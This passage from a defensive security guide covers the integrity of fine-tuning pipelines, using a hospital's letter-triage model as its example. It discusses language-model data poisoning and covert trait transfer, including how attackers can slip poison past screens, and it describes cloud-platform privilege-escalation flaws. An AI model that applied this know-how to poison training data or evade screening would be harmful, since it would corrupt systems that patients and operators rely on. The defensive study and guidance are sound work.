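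The Phantom Transfer attack described earlier, which hid a preference for a subject such as Catholicism in short answers, is a variant that works across model families. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences against it. Word counts and judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, roughly the share of clean examples they flagged by mistake. Giving the judge an exact description of the attack barely helped, partly because the researchers had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove examples it flagged as suspicious when they built the dataset. A real attacker could do the same with any public model.

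Having another model rewrite every answer worked better, but unevenly. The rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named Ronald Reagan as a favourite fell from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

Researchers have also tried to trace a trait to the examples that cause it using data attribution, which estimates from gradients how much each example contributes to a chosen behaviour. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three attribution methods on three models. For one model's preference for dogs, the best method selected 30% of the examples, which were enough to produce the full effect, and removing the highest-ranked examples sharply reduced the preference. The method worked less well for a preference for elephants in the same model, and hardly at all on whole examples in another model. The defender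 also has to know which trait to look for. A newer method, STIFLE, is more promising. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that it prevented the transfer of traits without harming performance on the task.

The hospital is less exposed to this than a company that trains on model-written text, because people write its letters. Its main risk would be a contractor who used a language model to label the data without saying so. Weckbecker and colleagues cite a study in which traits passed from one model to another through simple preference labels. Asking which model wrote or labelled the data, and testing that model for unwanted traits, will probably reveal more than reading its output.

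### What a partial screen achieves

Suppose someone has put 100 poisoned letters among the hospital's 20,000, and a screen flags 70% of the poisoned letters and 2% of the good ones. It flags 70 poisoned letters and misses 30. It also flags 398 of the 19,900 good letters, so only 70 of the 468 flagged letters, or 15%, are poisoned.

The 30 that remain may be too few to plant a backdoor, since 40 had no effect in the shop experiment and GPT-3.5-turbo needed at least 50 in the German-switching task. But an attacker who expects the screen can add more. To get *k* letters past a screen that detects a fraction *r* of them, the attacker must submit *k*/(1 − *r*).

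| Detection rate | Left from 100 poisoned letters | Letters an attacker must submit for 100 to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94 | about 106 |
| 70% | 30 | about 333 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 |

This assumes that the screen is equally likely to catch every poisoned letter. In practice, it may catch all of one kind of poison and none of another, and an attacker with a copy of the screen can submit only the letters that pass.

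The number of flags won't reliably reveal the attack either. With no poison, the screen would flag about 400 letters. The 68 extra flags would stand out if the false positive rate were constant, but a rise from 2% to 2.4% between months would add more than that.

The hospital therefore gains most from having someone read the flagged letters. Reading all 468 takes about eight hours at a minute each. The reader doesn't need to recognise all 70 poisoned letters, because once staff confirm a handful of false labels from one contractor, they can use the source record to remove the whole delivery, including the 30 that the screen missed. If the hospital only deletes the flagged letters, those 30 stay in the dataset and nobody learns that there was an attack. Deletion would also tend to remove unusual letters, which may describe rare conditions that the model most needs to learn.

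### When screening is worth its cost

Small jobs have an advantage because a person can read everything the screen flags. If the same screen wrongly flagged 2% of a billion web pages, the developer would have to delete most of those 20 million harmless pages unread. Deleting them can still be worthwhile, since losing 2% of such a large dataset usually does little harm.

Duplicate checks are worth running on every job because they take minutes and also find ordinary mistakes. For a job with a high integrity score, such as the hospital's, the four-hour label review and the comparison with and without the contractor's labels are also worth doing, partly because they catch careless labelling, which is far more common than sabotage. The brochure adapter's scores are low, so it doesn't need the review or the comparison.

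A safety classifier works better on conversations collected from strangers than on referral letters, which are full of injuries, drugs and personal details. A language-model judge is more flexible, but the hospital would have to run it somewhere allowed to hold patients' data.

Published detection rates are a weak guide to which screen to buy. Li and colleagues surveyed fine-tuning security and found that a defence designed for one stage of the process rarely worked against attacks from another. The hospital can test a screen itself by copying the dataset, changing 50 urgent labels to "routine" in the copy, and counting how many of those 50 the screen flags. If it flags 35, the true detection rate for that kind of tampering is probably between 56% and 81%. If it flags one or two, which is about as many as it would flag among any 50 letters, staff can spend those eight hours on relabelling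 instead.

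## Keeping data, code and checkpoints unchanged

The hospital group might finish screening its letters on Friday and start training on Monday. Over the weekend, anyone with write access to the storage bucket could change the letters, and the model would learn from data that nobody had screened. The training job therefore needs to confirm that it is reading exactly what the manager approved.

### Hashes and signatures

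The usual way to check that a file hasn't changed is to compare hashes, the fingerprints mentioned earlier. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash whether the file holds one letter or 20,000. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one "urgent" to "routine" gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so an attacker can't alter the dataset and then adjust it until the hash matches again.

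But anyone can compute a hash, so a person who changes the data can also update a list of hashes stored beside it. A digital signature prevents this with two linked keys, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signer uses a private key to sign the list, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If one character of the list changes, the check fails, and only the holder of the private key can make a new signature that passes.

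### From approval to the start of the job

For the hospital's dataset, the procedure has six steps.

1. Copy the approved files to a new folder and compute a hash of each one.
2. Put the hashes in a single list, along with the file names, the dataset's version and the job it is for.
3. Have the manager sign the list.
4. Store the list and its signature where the training account can read them but not write.
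5. When the job starts, copy the data to the training machine, check the signature and compute the hashes again from that copy.
6. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or extra, stop the job and alert someone outside the team that runs it.

The job name in step 2 stops someone from reusing an old list. Last month's dataset still has a valid signature, so without the job name, an attacker could bring back false labels that staff have since removed. Step 5 copies the data first because someone could change the bucket between the check and the moment training reads it. Extra files matter because many training scripts read everything in a folder, so an attacker could add a file without touching the approved ones.

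*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a single signature over the whole list of file hashes. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could combine this month's letters with last month's labels and every signature would still pass. The separate hashes are still useful because they show which file changed, and several machines can compute them at once for a very large dataset.

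The check should run in a launch program that the training team can't edit. If it is a line in the training script, anyone who can change the script can delete it. The training account also shouldn't have access to the private key, or anyone who takes over that account can sign anything. To limit the damage from a stolen key, the coalition suggests certificates that expire soon after use, such as those from Sigstore, an open-source signing project. Someone who steals the manager's login could still sign with one of these certificates.

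A strict check will sometimes stop a job because a clerk corrected a typo. The hospital then has to approve a new version, which may take a day, but it can keep using last month's model to sort letters in the meantime.

### A change the check catches and one it misses

Suppose someone with stolen credentials opens the bucket on Saturday and relabels 100 urgent letters from one clinic as "routine". On Monday, the hash of the label file doesn't match the recorded one, so the job stops before training begins, as it would if only one label had changed. Nobody has to recognise a false label, so the check works even on borderline letters that would fool a second reader.

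Now suppose the contractor put the same 100 false labels in its delivery two weeks earlier, and the screening missed them. The manager signs a list of hashes computed from files that already contain the false labels, so every hash matches on Monday and the hospital trains a tampered model on data with a valid signature.

A signature shows that data has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the data was sound. The coalition likewise says that signing a model guarantees neither its performance nor its robustness.

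Hashing earlier helps establish where a fault came from. If the hospital hashes the contractor's delivery on arrival and later finds false labels in a file that still matches its original hash, the labels were already there when the file arrived. Without that first hash, the hospital and the contractor could each blame the other.

Signed software has the same weakness. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the backdoored release in the LiteLLM attack described earlier had valid signatures because the project's legitimate build system had produced it. Users who checked the signature would have installed it anyway.

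### Code, settings and models

The signed list should also cover everything else the job uses, because an attacker who can't change the letters may be able to change those other inputs instead.

| Item | What to record | A change this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation set | Hashes in a separate list, signed by a second person | Someone removes the urgent letters that a bad model would get wrong |
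| Training code | Exact version in the code repository | An added line skips one clinic's letters |
| Container image | Hash of the image, not a label such as "latest" | Someone replaces a library |
| Settings | Hash of the file | The job reads another dataset or uses a higher learning rate |
| Base model | Hash of every file, including the one that splits text into tokens | Someone swaps the weights |
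| Output checkpoint | Hash computed as soon as the job writes it | Someone replaces the model before release |

The base model is the largest item. With 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, it takes up about 16 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hash in about a minute.

The coalition recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. If the hospital trains an adapter, the record should include the hash of the adapter's base model, and the live system should load the adapter only with that model. Standard tools don't enforce this match, so the hospital has to build the check itself.

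Customers of a fine-tuning service can hash only their own data, settings and evaluation set, because the provider holds the base model and can replace it. In a test that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, GPT-4's score on a prime-number task fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and its users had no list of changes and no way to return to the old version. A customer can ask for a dated version and a promise to keep it available, but has to trust the provider to keep that promise.

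### Tracing a model back to its data

The launch program should write one signed record for each run, containing the hashes of all the inputs, the random seed, the GPU type, the name of whoever approved the run and the hash of the resulting checkpoint. The model registry then lists the model under the checkpoint's hash, and the live system logs that hash with every label it produces.

Suppose a doctor reports that an urgent letter arrived marked "routine". The log contains the hash of the model that labelled it, and that model's run record contains the dataset version. If an investigator finds false labels in that dataset, they can use the source records to trace the labels to a delivery and a labeller. They can then search for every other dataset that includes the same delivery, and every model trained on any of these datasets.

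If the live log doesn't include the hash, operators can't trace an answer back to the versions that produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system in which three components changed within the same two weeks and its answers got worse. Its operators couldn't tell which change was responsible, because they had no record linking each answer to those versions. Cesarano and Monperrus also recommend recording release decisions, since lowering a test threshold can put a different model into service without any change to the training.

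Software teams already have formats for this kind of record. In-toto produces signed records of each step in a pipeline, and SLSA grades how well a build process is protected. Both suit the hospital's container image and training code but fit models less well. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the two frameworks assume each product has one parent and that repeating a step gives the same result. A tuned model has at least two parents, its base model and its dataset, and repeating the training usually gives different weights.

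The records are also only as trustworthy as the system that writes them, so an attacker who controls the training machines can get a valid record for a poisoned run. Proof from the hardware of what ran can make this harder. Batzolis and colleagues add that attackers can alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records can reveal sensitive information about an organisation's systems. The hospital should protect these records as carefully as the letters.

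### Signing tools and bills of materials

Tools for signing models are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). In June, OpenSSF published the signature file format as a specification. One signature in this format can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets.

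The best-documented user of model signing is the chip maker NVIDIA. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all of its own models in its public catalogue since March 2025. In 2026, Batzolis and colleagues still wrote that many models were distributed without any integrity check because no standard had been widely adopted. If the hospital's base model has no signature, staff can record its hash at the first download. The hash will reveal later changes, but not those made before the download.

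A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what a version for AI should contain. Its seven groups of entries cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. A model's entry should include its hash and, for a tuned model, the model it started from. The hospital's run records would already supply much of this information.

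These lists are most useful when a component turns out to be bad. After an attack like the one on LiteLLM, staff could search them and find the affected container images in minutes, but only if somebody does the search. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 document calls a bill of materials "not sufficient" on its own and recommends connecting it to tools that scan for known weaknesses.

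Bills for most public models would contain little detail. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to produce bills for all 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had the required fields, but information about limitations and responsible use was often weak or missing. The required fields cover little more than the format and the model's identity, so the hospital can receive a bill that meets the minimum but doesn't describe how the model was trained.

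A bill of materials can also be forged. Erfan and colleagues mention a research tool, AIBoMGen, that generates and signs the bill while the model trains, which leaves less opportunity to forge one afterwards.

### Snapshots, live data and old versions

The procedure so far relies on a snapshot, a fixed copy of the data at one moment. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS create snapshots and give each one an identifier, while the working copy keeps changing. A snapshot suits a monthly job because letters that arrive after Friday can wait for the next run.

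Some systems need to learn from data as it arrives. A news recommender trained on last month's articles would be of little use, so its operator can't sign a complete list of training articles in advance. The operator can instead divide the stream into hourly batches, then screen and hash each batch before training reads it. An investigator could later see exactly what the model learned from, but automatic filters would have done nearly all the screening. In reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples, the developer can approve the tasks and the scoring program beforehand but can only record the model's answers afterwards.

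The record should also include the order of the data, because Souly and colleagues found that the position of poisoned examples changes their effect. On a large cluster, the order can depend on how many GPUs are working. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues avoided this when they trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model at the company Gensyn. Their program computes the order of the documents from the random seed and the list of data files, so the order stays the same if the cluster changes size or restarts.

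The hospital can keep old versions cheaply. A year of monthly datasets takes up about half a gigabyte, and twelve full checkpoints take up about 190 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing all of them costs roughly four dollars a month.

Privacy is a better reason to delete old datasets, because each one is another copy of patients' letters. A reasonable minimum is to keep a dataset for as long as any model trained on it is in use, plus the time it might take to discover a wrong label. The hospital can keep the run records much longer, since they are tiny and contain no letters. If it has to delete one patient's letter sooner, a separate hash for each letter lets it show that the others are unchanged.

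### Repeating a job exactly

Hashing the inputs and the output doesn't prove that the inputs produced the output. Someone who controls the training machine could swap the checkpoint before the job hashes it. The hospital could rule this out if it could repeat the run elsewhere and get an identical file.

Runs normally differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 4 + 4 is 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,010 after rounding. But 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and the tiny differences grow over thousands of updates.

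OPEN-1B is a counterexample to Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that training is inherently non-reproducible. Its developers fixed the order of every addition, so anyone can replay a single training step on other hardware, even a different brand of processor, and get exactly the same bits. They published a hash for every step. If someone had tampered with 100 steps, auditors who replayed a random 1% of the run would have about a 63% chance of replaying at least one of them. With only one tampered step, the chance would be 1%, so the developers want many volunteers to divide the whole run among them.

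They put the training time at about five times that of ordinary training, but that figure leaves out the hashing at every step. With hashing included, their speed measurements imply a factor of 6.7. They also used lower-precision arithmetic than the ordinary training they compared it with, and the gap was wider at equal precision.

Making training exactly repeatable slows it less if the hardware stays the same. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in these models, when the order of addition is fixed. DeepSeek claims "minimal performance overhead" for its repeatable training in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). That is the company's own assessment, and the low overhead depends on low-level code that DeepSeek wrote for the purpose.

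The hospital doesn't need to write anything like that, because most machine-learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, which gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software. The hospital could train in this mode, then repeat the job in a separate account on the same type of GPU, with the same container image and drivers. The second run would cost less than $20 even if the mode doubled the training time. If the hashes of the two checkpoints matched, that would be strong evidence that the approved inputs produced the checkpoint, though those inputs could still contain false labels.

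If the hashes differ, staff should first look for a difference in drivers or hardware, which is a much more common cause than an attack. If they find none, they can run both models on the same test letters and keep the new one out of service until they can explain any differences in their outputs.

The hospital can repeat the data preparation even if it doesn't repeat the training. Removing duplicates and splitting text into tokens should produce identical files every time, so a second machine can redo both steps and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend this because training is then the only step the hospital has to trust without checking.

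## Controlling who can start, change or read a training job

The hospital's signed list of hashes reveals any change made after the manager's approval, unless the person making the change can also sign. An engineer who can both edit the data and sign the list could mark 100 urgent letters "routine", sign a new list and start a job that passes every check. The hospital can prevent this by giving the two permissions to different people, but it relies on the cloud platform to keep them separate. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found several cases in which a minor permission on a major training platform let its holder do much more than its name suggested.

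### Who needs which right

Both people and programs with their own service identities need access to a training job. The table lists the least access each one needs for the hospital's monthly job.

| Person or program | Write data | Approve data | Launch a job | Read checkpoints | Release a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export program | Adds new letters | No | No | No | No |
| Contractor | Adds label deliveries to quarantine | No | No | No | No |
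| Data engineer | Builds the dataset from accepted deliveries | No | No | No | No |
| Referral manager | No | Signs the list of hashes | No | No | Gives second approval |
| Training engineer | No | No | Asks the launch program to start one | Yes | No |
| Launch program | No | No | Starts jobs whose signatures match | Hashes them | No |
| Training job | No | No | No | Writes them to one folder | No |
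| Tester | Evaluation set only | No | No | Yes | Gives first approval |
| Live system | No | No | No | Reads the released model only | No |

Four people are enough to fill the roles in the table, and a smaller team can combine some of the roles. For example, one engineer could prepare the data and run the training if the manager approves the data and a clerk from the referral service tests the model. But nobody should both write and approve data, or both train a model and release it.

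Separating writing from approval prevents someone with a single stolen login from changing the data unnoticed. It also helps catch honest mistakes, because people are bad at spotting errors in their own work. When the manager finds a wrong label, the delivery should go back to the data engineer, even if the fix would take ten seconds. To correct the label directly, the manager would need write access, and the hospital would lose the separation.

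The limits in the training job's row matter because the job runs thousands of packages that nobody at the hospital has read. With those limits, a malicious package can spoil this month's model but can't alter next month's letters or put a model into service.

The table leaves out the cloud administrator, who can grant any of these rights to anyone, including themselves. The hospital needs an administrator, but it can require a second person to confirm each change to these rights, and it can send an alert about the change to someone outside the administrator's team.

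### When a second approval is worth the delay

With this division, one person already builds each dataset and another approves it. A second approver helps most when the two approvers check different things. If each would miss 30% of bad changes and they judge independently, both would miss 9%. Two people who skim the same summary will tend to miss the same changes. The manager could compare each clinic's labels this month with last month's, while an engineer reads the list of changed files and settings.

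For the routine monthly dataset, one approval after screening is probably enough. A second is worth a day's delay for changes that affect many later jobs, such as a new data source, a different base model, an edit to the launch program or a new permission for a service identity. There might be five of these a year. Releases also need two approvals, because after release a wrong label can reach a patient. Returning to an earlier approved model should need only one, since waiting for a second could do harm.

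A large developer can't require approval for every launch, because its researchers may start hundreds of experiments a day. It can let them launch freely in an area from which no model can reach the public, and require approval when a model or dataset leaves that area. The hospital can treat its own deliberately mislabelled test runs the same way.

### The rights a job borrows

A training job usually runs with the rights of a service identity, not those of the person who started it, so whoever chooses the job's code decides what that identity does. *ModeLeak*, a November 2024 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that anyone with permission to create a custom training job on Google's Vertex AI platform could use the job's default service identity to read, write and delete data in all of the project's storage buckets. With those defaults,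 the hospital's training engineer could have rewritten every letter, despite having no permission to write data under the hospital's table.

The report's second flaw meant that if a team deployed a malicious model from a public hub, the model could copy every other model deployed in the project, including the adapters from private fine-tuning jobs. Google has fixed both flaws, but Unit 42 still advises customers to keep test and production environments apart and to let very few people deploy models alongside sensitive ones.

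Amazon's equivalent platform, SageMaker, had a similar default. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reported in May 2025 that the quick set-up created a role that could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's account. Some of those buckets held scripts and templates that other Amazon services run, so an attacker who compromised a notebook (an interactive page for writing and running code) could take over systems unrelated to AI. Amazon narrowed the default and emailed affected customers, but SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* notes that the narrower permissions apply only to newly created roles. An organisation that set up its account in 2024 may still have the old permissions unless somebody has edited the role.

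Even a read-only role can give too much access. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) examines Vertex AI clusters that run Ray, a tool for spreading work over many machines. It reports that someone with Vertex AI's Viewer role could take full control of a cluster's main machine and from there read and write the project's storage. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended", and the default was still in place when they published in January 2026. They recommend checking who holds the Viewer role and limiting the relevant permission to people who need the cluster.

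The hospital trains on a single GPU and has no reason to run a Ray cluster, so this problem mostly affects larger jobs. But organisations often give auditors and managers a Viewer role because it sounds safe.

Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* says that ready-made roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs, and recommends custom ones. Custom roles take effort to write and can break when the platform changes. The hospital would need fewer than ten, which would take a few days to write. A company with hundreds of different jobs might reasonably start with the jobs that handle its most sensitive data.

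Unit 42's *Double Agents* found another broad default in Vertex AI's service for running AI agents, where an agent's service identity could read all the storage in the customer's project. Google revised its documentation and suggested that customers replace the default with their own service identity. The same remedy works for training jobs. The hospital's job needs an identity that can read only one dataset and one base model and write to only one folder.

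### Storage that holds programs as well as data

Cloud platforms often keep their own scripts in the same kind of storage as the customer's files. Orca Security, a cloud security vendor, found that Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning stored the scripts that start each pipeline step in an ordinary storage account. Anyone who could write to that account could change what the pipeline ran, even with no rights in the machine-learning service. In Orca's test, a user with access only to storage became an owner of the whole subscription, because the training machine ran with the rights of the person who had created it.

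Microsoft replied that this was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the training machines. It then clarified its documentation and changed the platform to run a saved snapshot of each script, so later edits in storage no longer affect scheduled jobs.

Microsoft's position is reasonable for customers who know about it, but many wouldn't guess that an account that delivers letters can also run programs. If the hospital's export program writes letters to the platform's default storage account, a fault in that program could expose the training code too. Keeping the letters in a separate storage account avoids this. Orca also advises customers to stop training machines from inheriting their creator's rights, which the machines did by default.

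NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes the same weakness in notebooks, which Azure keeps in the linked storage account. It also reports that users with the Reader role, another read-only role, could get the keys to that account. Microsoft has fixed that flaw, but users with write access to the workspace can still get the keys.

Orca, a vendor, says its own data show that at least 33% of Azure customers use the machine-learning service. The figure doesn't show how many of those customers had a risky configuration.

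### Signing keys that other users could read

Before running certain files, SageMaker's software library checks that nobody has replaced them. Its method, called HMAC, used one secret key for both signing and checking, whereas the hospital's signature has a separate key for each. Anyone who could read SageMaker's key could therefore forge a valid signature. In 2026, three separate announcements said that other users in the account could read it.

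The first appeared in February, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The other two came from Amazon, in AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) and AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026). (A CVE number is a public identifier for a software flaw.)

| Month | Where the key was visible | Fixed in library versions | Further work for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
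| February | Descriptions of training jobs | 3.2.0 and 2.256.0 | None stated |
| May | Descriptions of deployed models | 3.8.0 and 2.257.2 | Rebuild existing models |
| September | Definitions of pipelines | 3.11.0 and 2.256.0 | Update existing pipelines |

In all three cases, a user who could view the description and write to the matching storage could run their own code in someone else's job, model or pipeline. The May notice also covered a component that loaded model files without checking them.

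Administrators freely grant permission to "describe" a job for monitoring, but in this case anyone with that permission could read the secret that protected the job's files. The September fix for version 3 of the library replaces the shared secret with a key pair whose private key never leaves the user's machine. Installing the update doesn't remove the old secret from the stored definitions of pipelines already on the platform, so those definitions have to be updated separately.

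The hospital's own signed list would still help if the platform's check failed, because the manager's private key isn't stored in SageMaker. But the list protects only the files that the launch program checks against it, so staff should find out which other files the platform loads by itself.

### Uploads to someone else's storage

Restricting roles inside an account doesn't protect a model if the software sends it outside the account. In *Pickle in the Middle*, another Unit 42 report, Hadad (2026) found this problem in Google's library for Vertex AI. If a user uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, the library chose a predictable bucket name and didn't check who owned the bucket. An outsider who owned that bucket could have received the model and replaced it before deployment, without any access to the customer's project.

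Google fixed the problem in two stages. According to The Hacker News (2026), version 1.144.0 made the bucket names unpredictable on 31 March, and version 1.148.0 added an ownership check on 15 April. Customers have to install the update themselves wherever the library runs, including in old notebooks and automated jobs. They can also protect themselves by naming their own bucket at each upload.

A vulnerability scanner might not alert the hospital that it needs to do this. Many scanners search by CVE number, and the upload flaw had none when the report came out in June. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* had no entry for it at the end of October. They do list a similar flaw in another part of the platform that could have allowed outsiders to steal or poison models, and state that customers don't need to take any action on it.

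The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, argues that this is a general problem, because cloud providers don't fully disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. Google and Microsoft promised in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws, but they decide which flaws are critical. The number of published flaws is therefore a poor way to compare platforms, since a provider that discloses more will look worse.

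Some existing entries contain very little detail. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has one sentence explaining a 2025 flaw in Azure's training machines: improper authorisation let an authorised attacker gain more rights. A customer couldn't use that to search old logs for signs of an attack.

The security companies demonstrated their findings in test accounts, which shows what was possible but not how often it happened to customers. Most of these companies also sell products that detect the same mistakes. Even so, the providers changed their software, defaults or documentation after most of the reports, which is good evidence that the problems were real.

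### Common weak points and their traces

Some access problems come from flaws in the platform, but six common ones are under the customer's control, and each leaves some trace in the logs.

| Weak point | What the logs may show | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Over-broad default role | The training job opens buckets it doesn't need | Give each kind of job its own narrow role |
| Public or widely writable storage | Reads without a login, or writes by an unexpected identity | Block public access and list the permitted writers |
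| Long-lived keys | A key in use from a new place, or after its owner has left | Replace keys with logins that expire within hours |
| Notebook with administrator rights | The notebook's identity creates accounts or changes permissions | Let notebooks read sample data only |
| Shared account for testing and production | A test job reads real letters or writes to the live registry | Use separate cloud accounts |
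| Open outbound network | Connections to unfamiliar addresses, especially large transfers | Allow only listed destinations |

The hospital should probably start by separating testing from production, because that limits the damage from the other five. A mistake in an experimental notebook with administrator rights does much less harm if the notebook is in an account with no patient letters and no live model.

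Outbound access is easy to close for a job like this. Once the base model and container image are in the hospital's own storage, training needs nothing from the internet, so the list of permitted destinations can be empty. Staff have to close access themselves on some platforms, such as SageMaker, where SentinelOne notes that notebooks have internet access unless the customer configures the network differently. A research team that installs new packages every day would need to permit some destinations or use an internal mirror.

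Many of these traces exist only if someone has turned on the right logs. Cloud providers generally record administrative actions, such as a role change, by default, but often don't record each read or write of a stored file. According to NetSPI, Azure's activity log shows when someone lists a storage account's keys, but customers need extra diagnostic settings to see changes to the files themselves. Without those settings, the hospital could learn that someone obtained a key but not whether they used it to change a label.

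Ready-made alerts also need adjusting to how often the job runs. Elastic's detection rule *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* raises an alert when a user starts SageMaker work under a role they haven't used in the last seven days, which is a good sign that someone is borrowing the role's permissions. But the hospital trains once a month, so its engineer would set off the alert every time, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. Looking back 40 days would avoid most of these false alarms.

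People who run training jobs shouldn't be able to edit the jobs' logs. Microsoft lists tampering with monitoring records among the threats to AI systems and recommends logs that nobody can alter. The hospital can send copies of its logs to a separate account owned by its security team, and someone on that team has to read the alerts.

### Insiders on large and small jobs

The best-known public case of an insider sabotaging AI training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Online posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said the interference hadn't affected its commercial products or its large language models.

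In November 2024, Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), accusing him of tampering with code. These were allegations, not court findings. In December, a paper he had led won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, so he was a highly capable researcher.

ByteDance released few technical details, so it is hard to say which control would have stopped the interference. Signed data wouldn't have helped if the tampering was in the code. Pinning the code version for each job would have helped, as would stopping users from changing their colleagues' files and jobs. This kind of sabotage can also be mistaken for an ordinary failure, because research runs often crash or produce poorly trained models. A team may spend weeks looking for a bug before anyone suspects a colleague.

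The case also shows that a large company's main training run may be much better protected than the smaller experiments around it. Leading developers concentrate their defences on the weights of their most capable models. Anthropic, for example, said in May 2025 that its new protections included two-person authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

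Limiting transfer speed works well for very large files. At 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need almost 28 hours to copy one terabyte of weights, which gives the security team time to notice. At that speed, the thief could copy the hospital's 40 megabytes of letters in four seconds and its whole 16-gigabyte model in 27 minutes. Small jobs therefore need controls on where data can go, because a speed limit leaves the security team too little time to notice the theft.

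A small job is easier to protect in other ways. During a full-scale run, engineers must be able to restart from an earlier checkpoint or skip a batch of data when machines fail or the loss jumps, and someone could disguise sabotage as this kind of maintenance. The hospital's job is short enough that nobody needs to log in to the machine while it runs. If the job fails, the launch program can delete the machine and start again.

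The hospital is vulnerable because it has so few staff. A large developer can assign data, training, security and release to separate teams, while a small organisation often has one engineer who set up the account and still has full rights to it. If that engineer makes a mistake, loses a password or becomes angry with the employer, nobody else may be able to see what happened. The hospital can remove the two most dangerous combinations of rights without hiring anyone by giving the referral manager the only signing key for data and requiring a tester's approval for release.

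### Confidential computing

The controls so far assume the customer can trust the provider's staff and machines. Confidential computing reduces how much the customer has to trust them. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the files before working on them. With confidential computing, data stays encrypted in main memory, and the processor decrypts it only inside the chip. A provider's administrator who copied the memory would get unreadable data.

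Microsoft's listed options include AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which protect the main processor's memory. The GPU that does most of the training needs its own matching protection mode, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100.

Encrypted memory is useful only if the customer knows that the machine really has it. Attestation supplies the evidence.

1. As the protected machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads.
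2. The processor signs this hash and details of its own firmware, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The hospital's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the service sends the key that decrypts the letters.

Attestation shows that a genuine chip in its protected mode started the expected software. It doesn't show that the software is free of faults or that the person who launched it had permission. If an attacker uses a stolen account to launch the approved software, the attestation is still valid. Neither attestation nor a signature on the dataset can reveal labels that were false from the start.

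The hash may also cover less than a customer expects. On many systems, it covers the operating system and the first programs to start, but not the dataset or settings that arrive later. The hospital should include its launch program in the hash, so that a program with a known identity checks the rest against the manager's signed list.

The slowdown from confidential computing depends mainly on how many GPUs have to exchange data. On a single GPU, the main extra work is encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU. Phala Network, which sells confidential computing services, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries on an H100 in 2024. The test didn't include training, but training on one GPU also happens mostly inside the GPU. If the hospital's job slowed down by a similar amount, it would cost less than a dollar extra, not counting any higher rental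 price.

Confidential computing can make training on several GPUs far slower, because the GPUs exchange updates at every step and have to encrypt each exchange. Researchers at the University of Southern California reported in 2025 that training steps on four GPUs took eight times as long on average with confidential computing on, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell chips run at nearly the same speed with it on. If independent tests confirm this for training, confidential computing will become much more practical for large runs.

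The hardware has weaknesses too. Battering RAM, an attack published in October 2025 by researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a $50 device connected between a processor and its memory to defeat Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP protections on machines with older memory. TEE.fail, published later that month by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret attestation keys from Intel machines with newer memory. The researchers showed that the problem also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs.

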